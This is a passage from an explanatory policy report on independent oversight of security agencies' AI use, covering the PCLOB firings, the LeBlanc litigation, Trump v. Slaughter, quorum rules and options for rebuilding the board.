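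More outside review would also burden the security agencies. Patel and Toomey's requirement to report every existing or proposed system could slow the adoption of AI, which most of the Senate's panelists had wanted to speed up. The requirement has no exception for minor tools, so the authority could receive more notices than its staff could read. Bogen's deep dives would require less work from both the agencies and their overseers, but the board would have to know enough about the agencies' AI to choose the right subjects. Congress could combine the two approaches by requiring a short notice for every system and a full file only for those the authority selected.

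Bogen's statement suggests that the interests of reviewers and agencies partly overlap. A tool built on biased data sends investigators after bad leads while real threats go unnoticed, so the agency also has reason to want the errors found. This is a good argument for testing, but an agency could accept it and still prefer to do the testing itself.

The board does not appear to have published any report or recommendations based on the forum. PCLOB's *Events and Press* lists the airport report, but that review began about five years before the forum. The board lost its quorum six months after the forum.

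## Independence, the 2025 firings and the court cases on removal

Patel and Toomey want outside reviewers because they do not trust security agencies to police themselves. In Just Security, they write that agencies too often capture their own civil liberties offices, or sideline them through leadership and culture. Their examples come from surveillance, watchlisting, travel vetting and the detection of "insider threats" among government employees. They expect AI safeguards to fail in the same way, either because nobody enforces them or because "determined agency lawyers" interpret them away. The airport privacy review that Homeland Security's own officer had not carried out fits their account of internal oversight.

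Patel and Toomey argue for independence from the FBI, the CIA and the NSA, but say much less about independence from the president. They propose no protection against dismissal, and the statute for the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has no clause on removal either. Nine months after their article appeared, the president fired most of that board.

### The firings and the lawsuit

On January 21, 2025, the day after President Trump's inauguration, a White House personnel official emailed two of the board's Democratic members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, and gave them two days to resign. Neither did, and Trump dismissed both, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the case that followed, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. Trump had nominated both men in 2018.

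CFJC Today's *Federal judge blocks Trump’s firing of two Democratic members* reports that Trump also removed the third Democrat, who had only two days left to serve. That left the board with one member, the Republican Beth Williams, when it needed three for a quorum. Felten's firing also deprived the board of a computer scientist, the kind of member Patel and Toomey wanted the law to require.

LeBlanc and Felten sued in February. In their *Complaint* (2025), they argue that Congress rewrote the board's statute in 2007 "precisely to insulate the Board's oversight and advice functions from presidential control". They also allege that the only purpose of the firings was to deny the board a quorum and keep Congress and the public uninformed.

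Judge Reggie Walton ruled for the two fired members on May 21. He held in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *LeBlanc* opinion (2025) that Congress had protected members from dismissal without cause and that the Constitution allowed this. He declared the firings void and ordered the board and the White House personnel official to treat both men as members. The injunction did not bind Trump, as Bloomberg Law's *US Privacy Board Democratic Members’ Dismissal Overturned* (2025) notes.

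Six weeks later, on July 1, three judges of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended the ruling while the government appealed. The full court declined to reconsider. The judges had scheduled argument for late October, but on October 1 they put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided a related case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025).

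That case was *Trump v. Slaughter*, about the firing of a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Supreme Court ruled for the president, six to three, on June 29, 2026. Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision* reports that the next day the justices declined to take the case of a fired member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals.

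On November 17, a D.C. Circuit panel heard argument on the removal of members of "two obscure government boards", according to Birle (2026), *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*. PCLOB was probably one of them. Four days earlier, the Brennan Center had published an article by James (2026), *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urging the court to protect PCLOB's members. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

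To win, LeBlanc and Felten must show both that the statute limits the president's power to remove members and that the Constitution permits such a limit.

### Whether the statute limits removal

The original 2004 statute said members served "at the pleasure of the President" and worked under his general supervision. White House staff made more than 200 changes to the board's first annual report, and one member, Lanny Davis, resigned over the edits. Davis later told Congress the board could not provide independent oversight while the White House treated its members as staff. When Congress made the board independent in 2007, it deleted both phrases and gave members fixed terms.

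This history is the plaintiffs' best argument. If the president can still fire members at will, it is hard to see what Congress achieved by deleting the words that gave him that power. The members of Congress make this point in their Brennan Center for Justice brief and quote lawmakers from both chambers who said in 2007 that they wanted to free the board from the administration's influence.

But Congress did not replace the deleted words with a limit on removal, though it has written such limits for other agencies. Even Walton concluded that the text alone did not protect members. Under Supreme Court precedent, a fixed term limits how long an official may serve but does not guarantee that he will serve that long. The word "independent" may mean only that an agency is separate from other agencies.

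Walton instead inferred a limit on removal from the board's structure and function. He relied on *Severino v. Biden*, in which the D.C. Circuit had said that Congress can protect officials without an express clause if their work is incompatible with removal at will. The court still refused to protect a member of the Administrative Conference, which advises agencies on procedure. The conference has up to 101 members, about half of them from the government, and they serve three-year terms. PCLOB looks more like a traditional independent commission, with five members whose terms are longer than a president's.

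The appeals judges who suspended Walton's ruling applied a stricter test than he had, writing in the D.C. Circuit's *LeBlanc* order (2025) that a statute must use "very clear and explicit language" to restrict removal. They took the phrase from a Supreme Court decision issued four days earlier, too late for Walton to have considered it. They added that the Supreme Court had inferred protection from removal only for officials who decide cases, which the board does not do.

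The government also warned Walton that reading the statute as a guarantee of six years would protect members even from removal for serious misconduct, because the statute lists no grounds for dismissal. Members would then, oddly, have more protection than Congress gives officials whose statutes do list grounds. Walton avoided this result by holding that the president could still remove members for cause, but he had to supply that standard himself.

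The government probably has the stronger argument on this question under the test the appeals judges applied. But their order was preliminary, and in it they did not discuss the words Congress deleted in 2007. The judges deciding the appeal could give those deletions more weight.

### Whether Congress may limit removal

In 1935 the Supreme Court ruled in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* that Congress could protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal without cause. Congress then relied on the decision to create other independent agencies. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that such protection was still allowed for an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power", but overruled anything else that was left of *Humphrey's*.

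According to Roberts, the FTC clearly exercises executive power because it makes binding rules, investigates and penalizes businesses, and files lawsuits for the United States. PCLOB does none of this. It studies other agencies and reports what it finds, and cannot issue its own subpoenas.

Roberts also wrote that not every office Congress creates has executive power. He cited an earlier decision that contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely help Congress legislate. This passage is probably the plaintiffs' best hope. It had five votes, because Justice Clarence Thomas did not join that part of the opinion. The congressional brief, filed nine months before the ruling, called the board a "legislative aid" and gave pages of examples of lawmakers using its reports.

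The government's best answer is that Congress put the board in the executive branch. Roberts wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to help it with its own work but "may not foist those agencies upon the President". The board also advises the president and his agencies, and in *Severino* the D.C. Circuit had called such advice "a quintessential example of a purely executive function". Government lawyers quoted that line when they asked Walton to suspend his ruling, and they also cited the board's access to every agency's records and staff. Walton found neither argument persuasive and refused the request in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *LeBlanc* order (2025), but that was a year before *Slaughter*.

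In their brief, the members of Congress insist that the board must stay inside the executive branch, because agencies show it internal material that they might withhold from Congress. In their main example, the CIA kept the full extent of a bulk collection program even from the Senate Intelligence Committee until the board delivered its report. The board's position in the executive branch therefore makes it useful to Congress, but it also gives the government its strongest reason for saying that the president must control the board.

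The brief also quotes the statement in *Humphrey's Executor* that someone who can be dismissed at will "cannot be depended upon to maintain an attitude of independence". That still seems true of human psychology. The majority in *Slaughter* does not really dispute it, but holds that officials who exercise the president's power are supposed to depend on him.

The outcome also matters for the AI oversight authority. If the court rules only that the 2007 statute is unclear, Congress could write an express limit on removal into the law creating the authority. This would carry little risk, since Roberts notes that when the Supreme Court has found a removal clause unconstitutional, it has sought to strike the clause and leave the rest of the agency intact. If the court instead rules that advising the president is enough to count as executive power, even an express limit would not protect an authority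 inside the executive branch.

The AI oversight authority's best argument for independence under *Slaughter* would be that it cannot give orders. If it could shut down AI systems, it would be much harder to describe as a body that only investigates and informs.

### What a win would restore

Even if LeBlanc and Felten win, the board will not regain its quorum. LeBlanc's term runs until January 29, 2028, according to the order that the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia issued with Walton's opinion. Felten's term ended in January 2025, and the statute let him stay for at most another year, which ran out while the appeal was on hold.

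Only LeBlanc could return, and he and Williams would make two members if she was still serving. The president would have to nominate a third member and the Senate confirm them. As of September 2025, Trump had nominated nobody, according to the congressional brief.

A limit on removal might have kept LeBlanc and Felten in their seats in 2025, but a president can also disable the board by letting terms end and leaving the seats empty. The board had already dropped to one voting member in 2017 without any mass firing.

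### The board without a quorum

In 2024, the board adopted a policy for periods when it has no chair and too few members for a quorum. Its staff may finish projects that the board has already opened and publish the results, as they did with the airport facial recognition review. The board may not open new projects, give advice or publish reports in its own name, ask the attorney general for a subpoena, or send Congress the report that the statute requires twice a year.

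Williams defended the board's work under this policy at a technology policy conference in February 2025. "We are open for business," she said, adding that the board had lacked a quorum several times before. She was right that useful work could continue, as the airport report showed three months later. But she also acknowledged that the board could not officially open new projects until two more members joined her, so its staff could work only on existing ones.

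The congressional brief describes two other weaknesses of the policy. Staff may not widen a project, even if they discover something new while writing it up. Any remaining member can also block a staff report, which in 2025 gave Williams a veto over everything the board published.

These rules would be especially awkward for AI oversight. If an agency replaced a model halfway through a review, staff might be unable to examine the new one. Staff also could not seek a subpoena for a contractor's training data.

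The board's next major staff report came out in April 2026, the month Section 702 was due to expire. The members of Congress had wanted the board to examine three changes that lawmakers made when they renewed the law in 2024:

- The government could now demand help from almost any business with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. The Justice Department had promised to use this power only for one type of provider, but the promise might not bind later administrations.
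- Agencies could search the messages when vetting foreign travelers, even without a sign that the traveler was dangerous.
- The law's definition of foreign intelligence now covered international drug trafficking, which could sweep in more Americans' messages.

Nextgov reported that the single-member board had backed the Section 702 powers, and said in its headline that this raised questions about independence. Williams, the board's only member, had urged Congress in 2023 to let agencies search Section 702 data when vetting visa applicants. She could now block any staff report on the program, including one that criticized such searches.

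She may not have influenced the staff's conclusions, and they may have been right, but readers had less reason to trust the report than the board's earlier report on the program, in which the majority and the minority each published recommendations. Staff reports do not include separate statements from members, so nobody on the board could set out a competing view. Judges may also give a staff report less weight. Walton listed several appeals court decisions that drew on the board's reports, in one case because many of the surveillance procedures remained classified.

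### Ways to rebuild the board

The quickest way to restore the quorum would be for the president to nominate at least two members and the Senate to confirm them. This wouldn't require a new law, but the members might still hesitate to criticize a president who could fire them.

Congress could instead move the board, or a new AI oversight authority, into the legislative branch, alongside the Government Accountability Office. *Slaughter* does not rule out independent agencies that assist Congress, so the president would have a much weaker claim to control the members. But the agency would probably have worse access to information. After 9/11, the executive branch told only eight congressional leaders about a warrantless surveillance program, and lawmakers briefed this way cannot consult their staff or most colleagues. An agency working for Congress might meet the same resistance, even with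 a legal right to see the files.

The members of Congress whom Patel represented reject this trade. They want the board to stay in the executive branch with its members protected from dismissal, which is the arrangement *Slaughter* makes hardest to defend. Their brief is about surveillance and does not discuss the AI proposal.

A more modest reform would change what the board can do without a quorum. Congress could let the remaining members and staff open reviews and report to Congress, and it could end a single member's veto over staff reports. An AI oversight authority with these rules could keep opening reviews of new systems even if a president left seats empty for a long time, though its reports would carry less weight than a full board's.
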